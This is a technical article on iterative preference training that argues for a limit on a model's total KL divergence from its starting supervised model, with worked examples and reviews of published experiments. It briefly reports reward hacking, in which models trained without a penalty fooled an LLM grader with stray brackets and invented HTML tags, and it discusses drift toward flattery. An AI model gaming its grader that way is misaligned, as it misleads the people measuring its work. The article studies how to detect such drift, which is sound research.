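# Limiting Total Divergence from the Starting Model in Iterative Preference Training

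## Refreshed anchors and the distance from the starting model

In each round of iterative preference training, developers try to improve a language model by collecting comparisons between pairs of its responses and training it to produce more responses like the preferred ones. Several rounds can change the model a lot, but many pipelines measure each change only against the model from the previous round. A cumulative divergence budget instead limits how far the latest model may diverge from the supervised model that entered the first round.

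### One preference round

Before preference training, developers train a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. They then train it on prompts paired with good responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The result is the starting model, π0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes SFT as teaching format and basic instruction-following, and preference training as working on style and subtler preferences that are hard to quantify.

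A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a judge (a person or another model) preferred. The recorded comparisons cover only some of the possible responses, so developers usually fit a reward model to them. This is a second network that assigns a number r(x, y) to any response y to a prompt x. The numbers are usually related to the comparisons by the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers y1 to y2 is 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y2) − r(x, y1))). Equal rewards give an even chance, and a lead of one unit gives about 73%. Fitting adjusts the network to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. The fitted score is a proxy reward because it is used in place of the judge's preferences, and it inherits the judge's errors.

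*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) sets out the full cycle of iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as an algorithm. In round k, the previous model, πk−1, generates two responses to each prompt, and a judge labels the pairs. The developers fit a reward model to the labels, either from that round alone or from all rounds so far, and train against it to produce πk. In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues replaced the human judge with a reward model of 7 billion parameters, far larger than the proxy reward models fitted to its labels, which had 70 and 160 million. They used the larger model's score as the gold reward, the more trusted measure of whether a gain in proxy reward was real.

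The training step itself does not simply maximize the proxy reward. The standard objective is

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_anchor)

where the first term is the average reward of the model's own responses and the second is a penalty for departing from a reference model, the anchor. The coefficient β sets the price of each unit of departure. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety where the model might otherwise collapse onto a single high-reward answer. The objective also has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the anchor's probability for each response by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

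Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains towards the same optimum without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the exact solution to express the reward through the log of the ratio of the model's probability to the anchor's, so a classification loss on the preference pairs can adjust the language model directly. That loss still includes the anchor, and the choice of anchor matters as much for DPO as for reinforcement learning.

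### KL divergence in a small example

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same responses, KL(P ‖ Q) is the sum of P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y)) over all responses y, which is the average log-ratio for responses sampled from P. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

Suppose that one prompt has only three possible responses: a plain answer, a flattering answer and a refusal. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. One round of training shifts these to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The divergence of the new model from the old one is then

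0.5 · ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.1) = −0.168 + 0.277 + 0 = 0.109 nats.

Individual terms can be negative, but the total never is, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The total also depends on the order of the models. Averaging over the old model's responses instead of the new one's gives 0.097 nats. This asymmetry is one reason KL is not strictly a distance, although practitioners often call it one. With the new model first, as in the training objective, KL heavily penalizes a model that often produces responses its anchor almost never gave.

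A real language model has too many possible responses to list, so developers sample responses from the current model, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and average the differences.

### Fixed and refreshed anchors

In the first round, the anchor is nearly always π0. From the second round onwards, developers can either keep π0 or replace it with the model that the last round produced. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) state in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that they always use π0 as the reference, whereas a concurrent method by Hoang Tran uses the model from the last iteration. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, give the anchor for round t + 1 as πt and treat this as the standard setting of iterative DPO. Lambert describes the reference in KL penalties as usually static and most often the instruction-tuned model, though it can also be an earlier reinforcement-learning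 checkpoint.

Refreshing the anchor changes what the training log measures. The table continues the three-response example through a second round, with the anchor replaced between the rounds.

| Moment | Plain | Flattering | Refusal | KL to refreshed anchor | KL to π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of round 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| End of round 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Start of round 2, anchor now π1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.109 |
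| End of round 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.405 |

The model's probabilities are the same in the second and third rows, but the logged KL falls from 0.109 to zero because the log now compares the model with itself. The fifth column gives the round divergence at the end of each round, and the last column gives the total divergence. By the end of round 2, the log contains two modest round divergences, 0.109 and 0.090, and neither shows that the flattering answer has tripled in probability. Their sum is also not the total divergence of 0.405, because KL divergences do not add across rounds.

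*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports divergence from a fixed reference during a DPO run, with mean values of 0.022, 0.057, 0.083 and 0.082 nats per token at four successive checkpoints. The model moves away from the reference, and then the divergence levels off. Replacing the reference at the third checkpoint would have immediately reset the logged value from 0.083 to zero.

Developers still have technical reasons to refresh the anchor. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), a paper on vision-language models, describes how a fixed anchor can make the gradient of the DPO loss vanish late in training. If the preferred response has almost no probability under the anchor, the margin inside the loss can grow so large that the loss flattens out. Updating the anchor keeps the margin in a moderate range.

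*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses idealized iterative DPO with the previous model as the anchor, and proves that each non-trivial round brings the model closer, in KL, to the optimal model implied by the preferences. This is reassuring only if the preferences are right. If the judge systematically favours flattery, the theorem implies that training steadily moves the model towards flattery. Xiong and colleagues argue that Hoang Tran's design resembles a classic policy-gradient algorithm that optimizes the reward without a KL penalty. Every round of that design does include the penalty, but it ties the model less closely to the starting model each time the anchor moves.

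### The budget as a rule

A divergence budget restores the missing comparison. In its simplest form it is a short procedure:

1. Before the first round, store a copy of π0 and choose a limit B.
2. After each round k, measure the total divergence KL(πk ‖ π0) on a chosen set of prompts.
3. If the result exceeds B, act: stop training, reject the round, or correct the model and measure again.

In the example, both rounds would pass a limit of 0.15 nats per round, but only the first would pass a budget of B = 0.3 nats. The rule doesn't constrain the training objective, so a pipeline can keep refreshing its anchor for optimization and use the stored copy of π0 only for the check.

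This makes the budget different from a KL penalty, even one permanently anchored to π0. A penalty discourages departure from its anchor but doesn't limit it, so a large enough reward will outweigh the penalty. For example, the exact solution shifts the probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 when the flattering answer's reward exceeds the plain answer's by about 1.03 times β, with the refusal's reward in between. If all the reward differences double and β stays the same, the optimum moves to about 0.46 nats from π0, more than four times as far, and the flattering answer's probability rises to roughly 0.64.

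For the same reason, developers who choose β learn the resulting distance only by measuring it. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varies the penalty coefficient to produce a range of models, then plots each model's reward against its KL from the SFT model at the end of training. A well-tuned penalty can still limit much of the divergence in practice. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) plots KL to the reference separately from KL between consecutive policies, and in its well-tuned runs with a KL penalty, divergence from the reference grew at first and then rose only slowly. Such a run may never reach its budget, but the budget is meant for runs with larger rewards or more rounds than the person who set β expected.

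### Why limit the total

A limit on each round caps the size of a step but not the number of steps. Ten rounds can each stay under 0.15 nats with no limit set on the final model's distance from the starting model. Limits on smaller steps also leave total divergence unbounded. *OR Else* (2026) tests a training loss that stops pushing on a sample once its log-ratio has passed a boundary in the favourable direction. The policy could still drift, for example through shared parameters and later batches, and the paper names cumulative drift as the main problem it left unsolved.

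Whether that drift matters depends partly on the reward model. A reward model is most reliable on responses like those in its training data, so a policy that moves far from them can exploit undetected errors. But iterative training keeps supplying new data. Wolf and colleagues found that over-optimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stays flat or falls, tended to shrink over successive rounds as the reward models improved. Distance from π0 therefore differs from distance from the current reward model's training data, so a budget on distance from π0 is at best an indirect guard against reward model errors.

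The same experiments nonetheless give a reason to watch the total KL from the SFT model. When each round continued from the last model, this KL compounded. The model over-optimized again in the second round and did not recover, and its mean gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Restarting every round from the SFT model was the most robust choice, although it limits the gains from continued optimization. The model had 410 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

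Errors in the preference labels can accumulate in a similar way. Fu and Xue ran three rounds of DPO with refreshed anchors on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping 10% of the labels at random. Its win rate against the SFT model's responses rose from 56.8% to 61.5%, then fell to 59.7%. With no flipped labels, the win rate kept climbing, reaching 63.9% in the third round, so the decline requires movement in a partly wrong direction, not just movement away from the starting model.

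A second reason for a budget is to keep the model close to one that developers understand. They have usually tested the starting model and know roughly how it behaves, but that knowledge becomes less useful as training moves the model away from it. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied one way this can happen. They gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then ran cycles of DPO in which the latest model supplied the preferred responses and the initial model supplied the rejected ones. When each cycle continued from the last model, the trait grew over the cycles in most settings, in some runs to an extreme, while the responses usually stayed highly coherent. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the growth mostly disappeared. The trait still grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset per cycle,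 and even then it stopped growing after the second cycle. Roe and colleagues used the checkpoint that began each cycle as the anchor, so restarting also reset the anchor, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes. I still consider it the closest match to the concern behind a budget, which is that a model's character could change slowly with little effect on an ordinary quality score.

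Measurements from ordinary fine-tuning also suggest that distance from the original model matters. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models fine-tuned on downstream tasks lost both safety and helpfulness reward as their per-token KL from the base model grew. Lambert reports a finding by Shenfeld and co-workers that forgetting of earlier tasks closely tracks the KL between the initial and trained models (R² = 0.96), even though they measured the KL only on prompts from the new task. They averaged over the initial model's responses, whereas the training penalty averages over the trained model's. Neither result comes from repeated preference rounds, but both use the original model as the point of comparison, as do formal guarantees for quantilizers, agents that sample from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution's outputs. If the anchor is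 refreshed every round, the logged KL returns to zero each time and doesn't measure total divergence from the original model.

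## What training pipelines limit and record today

Some published training recipes keep the starting model as the anchor, others replace it during training, and several recent ones have no KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares these choices experimentally, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses them mathematically. The table sorts some of the recipes from these papers.

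| Anchor | Recipes and methods |
|---|---|
| Stays at the model that entered training | InstructGPT (OpenAI), Tülu 3 (Allen Institute for AI), online versions of DPO |
| Refreshed during training | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek), Kimi K1.5 and K2 (Moonshot AI), ProRL (NVIDIA), Trust Region DPO |
| No KL penalty | DAPO (ByteDance), Open-Reasoner-Zero, GLM-4.5 (Zhipu AI), Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) |

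Many of the recipes in the last two rows train mainly on problems with checkable answers, where a program supplies the reward. This reward is harder to exploit than a reward model fitted to human preferences, so the recipes' success without a fixed anchor only partly carries over to preference training.

Ackermann and colleagues found that the penalty's effect depends on the source of the reward. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. When a program checked the answers, the model reached 72.9% accuracy without a penalty and 72.4% with one. They then replaced the program with a second language model, which saw the correct answer and graded each response. Accuracy was then 55.5% with the penalty but only 1.9% without it, far below the 37.5% the model scored before training. Unpenalized models had learned to fool the judge, for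 example with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags.

### Anchor resets in a long training run

NVIDIA's prolonged reinforcement learning is the best-documented case of refreshing the reference model by hand. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on math, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction-following, in eight successive runs that took about 16,000 GPU hours. Their KL penalty was weak (β = 0.0001), but they observed that the KL term could still dominate the loss later in training, and the updates then shrank.

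Their remedy was a hard reset, which replaced the anchor with a more recent snapshot of the model and cleared the optimizer's state, the running averages that scale each update. They decided when to reset by watching the KL, the variety of the model's outputs, the length of its responses and its scores on held-out problems. The first run ended with unstable training and falling validation scores. Extending it without a reset produced a sharp drop in scores on competitive programming problems, whereas scores kept improving after a hard reset. They did two more hard resets, in the sixth and seventh runs.

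The final model improved on its starting point by 14.7% on math and 13.9% on coding. These gains also reflect new training data, changes to the reward and a longer context window, so they don't measure the value of the resets. Each reset changed both the anchor and the optimizer, so even the comparison with the extended first run can't separate the effects of those two changes.

In some runs, progress stalled and the KL from the current anchor spiked. Liu and colleagues responded by moving the anchor, and they describe no limit on total divergence. Under a divergence budget, such a spike would be a reason to check the distance from π0 and perhaps to stop.

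### Fixed and updated anchors for math agents

In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) describe a closer match to iterative preference training. They trained models to solve math problems over several turns, using a Python interpreter to run code. In each round, the latest model and its predecessor generated 30 solutions per problem. They paired a solution that reached the right answer with one that didn't, and trained on the pairs with a multi-turn version of DPO.

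At the end of every round, their algorithm can either keep π0 as the anchor or replace it with the model just trained. If it replaces π0, the procedure in effect optimizes reward without a penalty for moving away from π0, as in Hoang Tran's design.

The table gives their results for Gemma 1.1, a 7-billion-parameter model from Google, on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition-style problems.

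| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Iterated training, fixed anchor | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| Main run, after round 1 | 81.5% | 49.1% |
| Main run, final | 83.9% | 51.2% |

The main run, which updated its anchor, finished 4.0 points ahead of the fixed-anchor run on GSM8K and 3.2 points ahead on MATH. The test sets have 1,319 and 5,000 problems, so chance in the choice of problems would not usually produce gaps this large. I am cautious about crediting the anchor with all of the difference, because the main run was already ahead after its first round, when both methods should have had π0 as the anchor. Either later rounds with the fixed anchor lowered accuracy, or the runs differed in some other way. The result still gives a developer who cares mostly about accuracy a reason to update the anchor.

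### What the log shows after a refresh

Software defaults affect which divergence developers see. TRL, an open-source training library from Hugging Face, has an option that copies the current model's weights into the reference model at set intervals, either fully or blended with the old weights. Its 2025 documentation for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, defines the logged KL as the average divergence between the model and the reference model. A full copy therefore resets that reading, and the documentation lists no separate metric for divergence from the model before the first copy. If β is zero, the trainer logs no KL at all.

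The DPO trainer has the same limitation. It logs an implicit reward for each preferred and rejected response, which is β times the log of the ratio of the model's probability to the reference model's. Fully copying the current model into the reference also resets these rewards to zero.

Developers who want to know the total divergence have to record it themselves, as some researchers do. Wolf and colleagues tracked KL divergence from the SFT model in their iterated experiments, and Ackermann and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence from the initial model, even for runs whose reference model changed during training.

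### How much refreshing helped

Ackermann and colleagues used TL;DR, a task in which the model summarizes Reddit posts. They used a reward model with 8 billion parameters as the gold reward, both to label the preference pairs and later to evaluate the trained models. They sampled pairs of summaries from each SFT model, collected about 278,000 labels and fitted a proxy reward model to them.

They then trained with a variant of GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. One version kept the SFT model as its anchor, while the other replaced the anchor with the current model, usually every 200 gradient steps. The proxy reward model stayed the same throughout, so these stages weren't full preference rounds with fresh comparisons.

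The researchers also tested DPO and Trust Region DPO, which periodically replaces DPO's anchor with the current model. Gorbatovski and colleagues designed Trust Region DPO to stop DPO from lowering the probability of preferred responses along with rejected ones. The table shows how often the gold model preferred each system's summary to a reference summary.

| Model | SFT only | DPO | Trust Region DPO | GRPO, fixed anchor | GRPO, refreshed anchor |
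|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Refreshing the anchor raised Pythia 1B's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, higher than that of the model almost three times its size with a fixed anchor. It made no real difference for the larger Qwen model, which went from 82.5% to 82.0%. Trust Region DPO stayed within two points of ordinary DPO for every model. The researchers suspect that refreshing helps DPO less because DPO has no separate reward model whose errors refreshing could help avoid.

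The runs with a refreshed anchor also had a much stronger penalty. For Pythia 1B, the researchers tried β between 0.03 and 0.08 with the fixed anchor and between 0.2 and 0.4 with the refreshed one. If every stage reached its exact optimum, five stages at β = 0.3 would end at the same model as a single stage at β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps, two such runs had roughly equal proxy rewards, but the gold reward was significantly higher in the run with the refreshed anchor.

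An experiment by Ackermann and colleagues on Pythia 1B counts against NVIDIA's explanation. If refreshing helped only because the KL term had grown too large, a smaller β should have worked as well. But when they plotted gold score against KL from the initial model, no fixed β matched the refreshed runs. Lowering β in stages while keeping the original anchor did better than a constant β but still fell short. A model's gold reward therefore seems to depend on the route it takes as well as how far it ends up from π0, and a budget accounts for only the distance.

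In their own explanation, they assume that true quality changes gradually between similar responses, so a sharp peak in the proxy reward is probably an error. Long training against a nearby anchor tends to move the model away from such peaks, to a point where small changes to the model barely affect the proxy reward. In the Pythia 1B run, the gradient's size jumped after each refresh and then fell. The proxy's error on the model's current responses fell with it, so the next stage began with a more accurate reward model.

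The supporting proof covers continuous actions with Gaussian noise, a setting very different from text. It also doesn't rule out a broad, flat region where the proxy is wrong. A reward model that consistently overrates flattery might have such a region.

The advantage was less clear on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. Qwen models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters won 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% of comparisons with reference responses when the anchor was fixed, and 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% when it was refreshed. The researchers ran the whole pipeline, including SFT and reward modelling, three times in all for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Refreshing the anchor gave a lower win rate in two runs (22.3% against 25.1%, and 27.1% against 27.6%) and a higher one in the third (42.4% against 38.5%).

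Training length may be part of the reason. The smallest and largest models trained for at most 500 steps, enough for only two refreshes at the usual interval, and all runs could stop early. The best method at all three sizes in the main comparison had no KL penalty and instead penalized the size of the gradient directly. It won 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% of comparisons. A team that adopted it would have no anchor to refresh but could still use a budget.

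### Why small steps can reach a distant optimum

Huang and colleagues give a different reason to refresh, based on how often a model produces the best available response. They call this the model's coverage and measure it as the expected number of attempts needed to produce such a response, averaged over prompts. For one prompt, that is 1 divided by the probability of producing it, so lower numbers are better.

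Huang and colleagues prove that training with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method that PPO and GRPO build on, can ruin good coverage. They construct a task with a single prompt and a starting model that needs at most six attempts on average to produce the optimal response. The expected reward rises steadily during training, but the optimal response at first becomes exponentially rare. The number of steps needed to get within ε of the best reward, and stay there, grows exponentially in 1/√ε. They call this coverage collapse. It occurs even with exact gradients, and a KL penalty anchored to the starting model doesn't prevent it at any strength.

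A small example shows how a rising average can hide a shrinking chance of the best answer. Suppose that a model can give an excellent, a good or a useless response, with these rewards and probabilities:

| Response | Reward | Starting probability | After one policy-gradient step | After one exact KL-penalized stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.222 |
| Good | 0.95 | 0.700 | 0.714 | 0.738 |
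| Useless | 0 | 0.100 | 0.088 | 0.041 |

The average reward at the start is 0.865. In the simplest model, which stores one adjustable score per response, the gradient for each score is the response's probability times the gap between its reward and the average. This is 0.2 × 0.135 = 0.027 for the excellent response and 0.7 × 0.085 = 0.060 for the good one. The good response has the larger gradient because the model already produces it more often. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the average reward rises to 0.876, but the excellent response becomes slightly less likely. In the theorem's harder construction, the best response keeps losing probability until it has almost no effect on the gradient.

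A fixed anchor can't easily prevent this. The model must be free to move far enough to finish within ε of the best reward, so β can be at most roughly on the order of ε. A penalty that weak pulls the model back significantly only after the best response has already become very rare.

Refreshing allows a much larger β. In the exact solution for each stage, the best response always gets the largest factor exp(r/β), so its share can't fall. The last column of the table shows one such stage with β = 1. Each stage stays near its anchor and is therefore comparatively easy to solve, and the next stage starts from the improved model. After t exact stages, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

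β · ln(C) / t

where C is the starting model's coverage. In the example, C is 5, so 161 stages at β = 1 guarantee a shortfall of no more than 0.01.

A further theorem shows that if each stage ends close enough to its optimum, the reward still converges at almost the same rate. For most prompts, the model also remains at least half as likely as the starting model to give an optimal response throughout training. Common practice may not meet that condition. Huang and colleagues note that many pipelines take only one to four gradient steps per stage, whereas their theory requires solving each stage fairly accurately. Ackermann and colleagues likewise got better results from longer stages.

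The full guarantees cover only simplified models that learn linear weights over fixed features, and they treat a response as a single unit instead of a sequence of tokens. They also assume that the training reward is the true reward. The theory can therefore explain why refreshing speeds up optimization, but not why two runs with similar proxy rewards had different gold rewards. If the reward model is wrong, preserving coverage keeps access to the responses that it wrongly ranks higher.

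### What a hard limit would give up

A limit on total divergence doesn't have to bring back the problems of a fixed anchor. Coverage collapse comes from the training gradients, which a budget check doesn't change. But developers might lose any improvement that requires exceeding the limit.

That loss can be calculated in the idealized setting of Huang and colleagues. As exact stages accumulate, the model approaches a version of π0 that gives only optimal responses. If π0 gave an optimal response with probability p, the KL of this final model from π0 is ln(1/p), and the total divergence never exceeds that value. In the example, p is 0.2, so the total divergence approaches 1.61 nats. A model that always gave the good response would be 0.36 nats from π0 and would have a reward of 0.95. A limit of 0.5 nats would therefore reduce the reward by at most 0.05.

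The required divergence is much larger when π0 rarely succeeds. If π0 solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a model that always solves it must diverge from π0 by at least 6.9 nats on that prompt. A limit of 1 nat would cap the success rate at about 22%, however the developers trained the model. Refreshing doesn't change this cap, but it may help training reach it. Stopping the ideal run exactly at the limit gives the highest-reward model within that distance, because the optimum for every KL limit lies on that run's path.

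Real training is less efficient, because a network can also change its wording, length or formatting in ways that add divergence without earning reward. In the summarization experiments, the refreshed runs compared well even when the researchers plotted them against total KL, so I expect a moderately generous budget would keep much of that gain. The effect on NVIDIA's long run is harder to guess. The team wanted the model to move beyond its original abilities, and a tight limit could have blocked some of that improvement.

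### Proposals and current practice

A limited search found no published pipeline that rejects or stops a whole round because total divergence has exceeded a set limit. Researchers instead report using other evidence to make decisions. Xiong, Shi and colleagues chose the best model from all rounds by its score on a validation set. NVIDIA's team intervened when validation scores fell or stalled, or when KL from the current anchor spiked. Ackermann and colleagues used the win rate during training to decide when to stop the AlpacaFarm runs early.

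A hard limit on total divergence is still a proposal, although its parts already exist. Researchers have measured KL from the initial model while moving the anchor, and they have used validation scores to make decisions about whole rounds. Laboratories may also have unpublished internal rules. Nobody seems to have published a test of the combination, with a limit set before training and a report of which rounds it stopped.

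## Adding up divergence over rounds

When a developer refreshes the anchor every round, adding the KL readings from the end of each round usually gives the wrong total divergence from the starting model. The sum can be several times too small, and occasionally it is too large.

### Why round divergences do not add

Unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the divergences of individual rounds can add up to less than the total divergence from the starting model, π0. Suppose that π0 gives a certain harmful response to a prompt once in a million attempts. The first round raises its probability to 1%, and the second raises it to 50%. The round divergences are 0.08 and 1.61 nats, which sum to about 1.7 nats, but the total divergence is 6.21 nats.

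The first round multiplied the harmful response's probability by 10,000, but its KL was tiny because KL(π1 ‖ π0) averages over π1's responses, and only 1% of those are the harmful one. By the end of the second round, half of the model's responses are the harmful one. The logged KLs never weight the first round's increase by this higher frequency, because the second round's KL measures only the change from π1.

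An exact formula shows where the missing divergence went. For any response y, the log-ratio between the last model and the first is the sum of the log-ratios for the separate rounds, because the intermediate models cancel. Averaging over responses from the last model, πK, gives the telescoping identity:

KL(πK ‖ π0) = Σk E_πK[log(πk(y)/πk−1(y))]

The log for round k contains almost the same expression, but averaged over responses from πk. The two averages are guaranteed to be equal only in the last round. In the earlier three-response example, round 1's log-ratio averages 0.109 nats over π1's responses and 0.315 nats over π2's. The second average is higher because π2 gives the flattering answer more often. Adding round 2's 0.090 nats to the 0.315 gives the true total of 0.405 nats.

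The sum of the rounds' divergences underestimates the total divergence from the starting model when later rounds push further towards the responses that earlier rounds favoured, and overestimates it when they push away from them. If round 2 had exactly undone round 1, the total would be zero, but the two rounds' divergences would sum to 0.206 nats.

Dwork and Rothblum (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, show that if extreme log-ratios are rare enough in both of two small steps, the total divergence exceeds the sum of the steps' divergences by at most roughly the product of the two steps' spreads, plus smaller terms. The one-in-a-million response breaks that condition because its log-ratio in the first round is 9.2, while the average is 0.08.

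Using the sum of the per-round divergences in place of the total divergence can turn a valid guarantee into a false one. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use Pinsker's inequality to show that if rewards lie between 0 and R, the average reward can rise by at most R · √(KL/2). If the flattering answer has a reward of 1 and the others 0, the total of 0.405 nats gives a limit of 0.45, which is above the actual rise of 0.40. The sum of 0.199 nats gives a limit of 0.32, which is below the actual rise.

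### The same reward in every round

The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective makes it possible to calculate how fast the gap grows. If every round uses the same reward and the same β, and reaches its optimum, then

πk ∝ πk−1 · exp(r/β) ∝ π0 · exp(k·r/β) = π0 · exp(r/(β/k))

So k rounds with refreshed anchors produce the same model as one round from π0 with penalty β/k, as Ackermann and colleagues derive. For example, ten rounds at β = 1 give the same model as one round at β = 0.1. As the number of rounds grows without limit, the effective penalty approaches zero, leaving only reward maximization.

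*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the exact solution as a Bayesian update, with π0 as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Under this interpretation, refreshing the anchor with the same reward model counts the same evidence again in every round.

For example, if the reward over π0's responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and β = 1, each round multiplies the reward distribution by exp(r) and rescales it. This raises the mean by 1 and leaves the variance unchanged, so the mean reward after k rounds is k. Training changes probabilities only according to reward, so the KL between two models equals the KL between their reward distributions. For normal distributions with variance 1, this KL is half the squared difference in means, a special case of a formula in *Average-Case Averages* (2019).

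| Rounds | Mean reward | Sum of round divergences | Total divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 50 |

Each round diverges from the previous one by 0.5 nats, and the total divergence from the starting model after k rounds is k times the sum of the per-round divergences. After ten rounds, the sum is 5 nats and the total is 50. By the telescoping identity, the total is the sum of each round's log-ratio averaged over π10's responses, which is 9.5 for round 1, 8.5 for round 2, and so on down to 0.5 for round 10. A stronger penalty reduces both the sum and the total but does not change the ratio between them. With β = 5, each round adds only 0.02 nats to the sum, so after ten rounds the sum is 0.2 and the total is 2.

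Some evidence suggests that real training resembles the normal case. Korbak and colleagues cite a finding by Bai and co-workers that average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL from the starting model throughout RLHF training. In the normal case, a mean reward of k goes with a divergence of k²/2, so the mean reward is exactly proportional to the square root of the divergence.

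The total can't keep growing with the square of the number of rounds. If it did, the average response after ten rounds at β = 1 would score ten standard deviations above π0's mean, a score π0 would almost never reach. This growth lasts only while the rewards of the model's own responses stay equally spread out. As the model concentrates on a few high-scoring responses, the spread shrinks, and the total levels off at a limit set by how often π0 gives a top-scoring response.

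### Repeated best-of-4 distillation

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to match the results of best-of-n sampling while drawing only one response, then repeats the process from an updated anchor. Google DeepMind used a best-of-2 version, J-BOND, to fine-tune its Gemma 1.1 models.

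Taking the best of four responses, each already the best of four, gives the best of 16. Five exact rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to best-of-1024 from π0. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from its source is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. The max divergence, the largest log-ratio over all responses, is ln(n), because best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times as likely. Both formulas assume that each response is very improbable.

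| Rounds | Equivalent to | Sum of round KLs | Total KL | Total max divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.39 |
| 2 | best-of-16 | 1.27 | 1.84 | 2.77 |
| 3 | best-of-64 | 1.91 | 3.17 | 4.16 |
| 4 | best-of-256 | 2.55 | 4.55 | 5.55 |
| 5 | best-of-1024 | 3.18 | 5.93 | 6.93 |

The logs would record 0.64 nats for every round, but later rounds each add almost 1.39 nats to the total. Growth is close to linear here because best-of-n depends on a response's rank, not on the size of its lead, so even the best response's probability can grow at most fourfold per round. Unlike the logged values, the max divergences of the rounds can be added to get the total, so five rounds at 1.39 nats give 6.93 nats.

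In *BOND*, KL from the starting model rose linearly during training on Gemma 7B. This fits the pattern, although J-BOND moves its anchor continuously and has no separate rounds. Sessa and colleagues also compared replacing the anchor every 50 steps with keeping it as a running average of the model's weights. Rewards rose equally fast with both methods, but the running average led to significantly lower KL from the starting model.

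*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual KL formula is an upper bound. Its error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a billion, the formula overstates the KL for best-of-1024 by at most about 0.002 nats. Long responses often meet that condition, but short answers don't. If a prompt has only two answers and π0 gives each half the time, the total KL cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Five rounds of best-of-4 bring the total very close to that limit, but the divergences of the individual rounds sum to only 0.52 nats.

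### A sum that does bound the total

The max divergences of separate rounds always bound the total. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let Mk be the max divergence of round k. By definition, log(πk(y)/πk−1(y)) is at most Mk for every response y.
2. Add these inequalities over all K rounds. The intermediate models cancel, so log(πK(y)/π0(y)) is at most M1 + … + MK.
3. This holds for every response, including the one with the largest total log-ratio. The max divergence of πK from π0 is therefore at most the sum.

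KL is the average log-ratio and can't exceed the maximum, so the same sum also bounds the total KL. The bound on max divergence is exact when the same response has the largest log-ratio in every round, as in repeated best-of-4. The proof doesn't depend on how developers choose each round's β, data or length, so they can set these after seeing earlier results.

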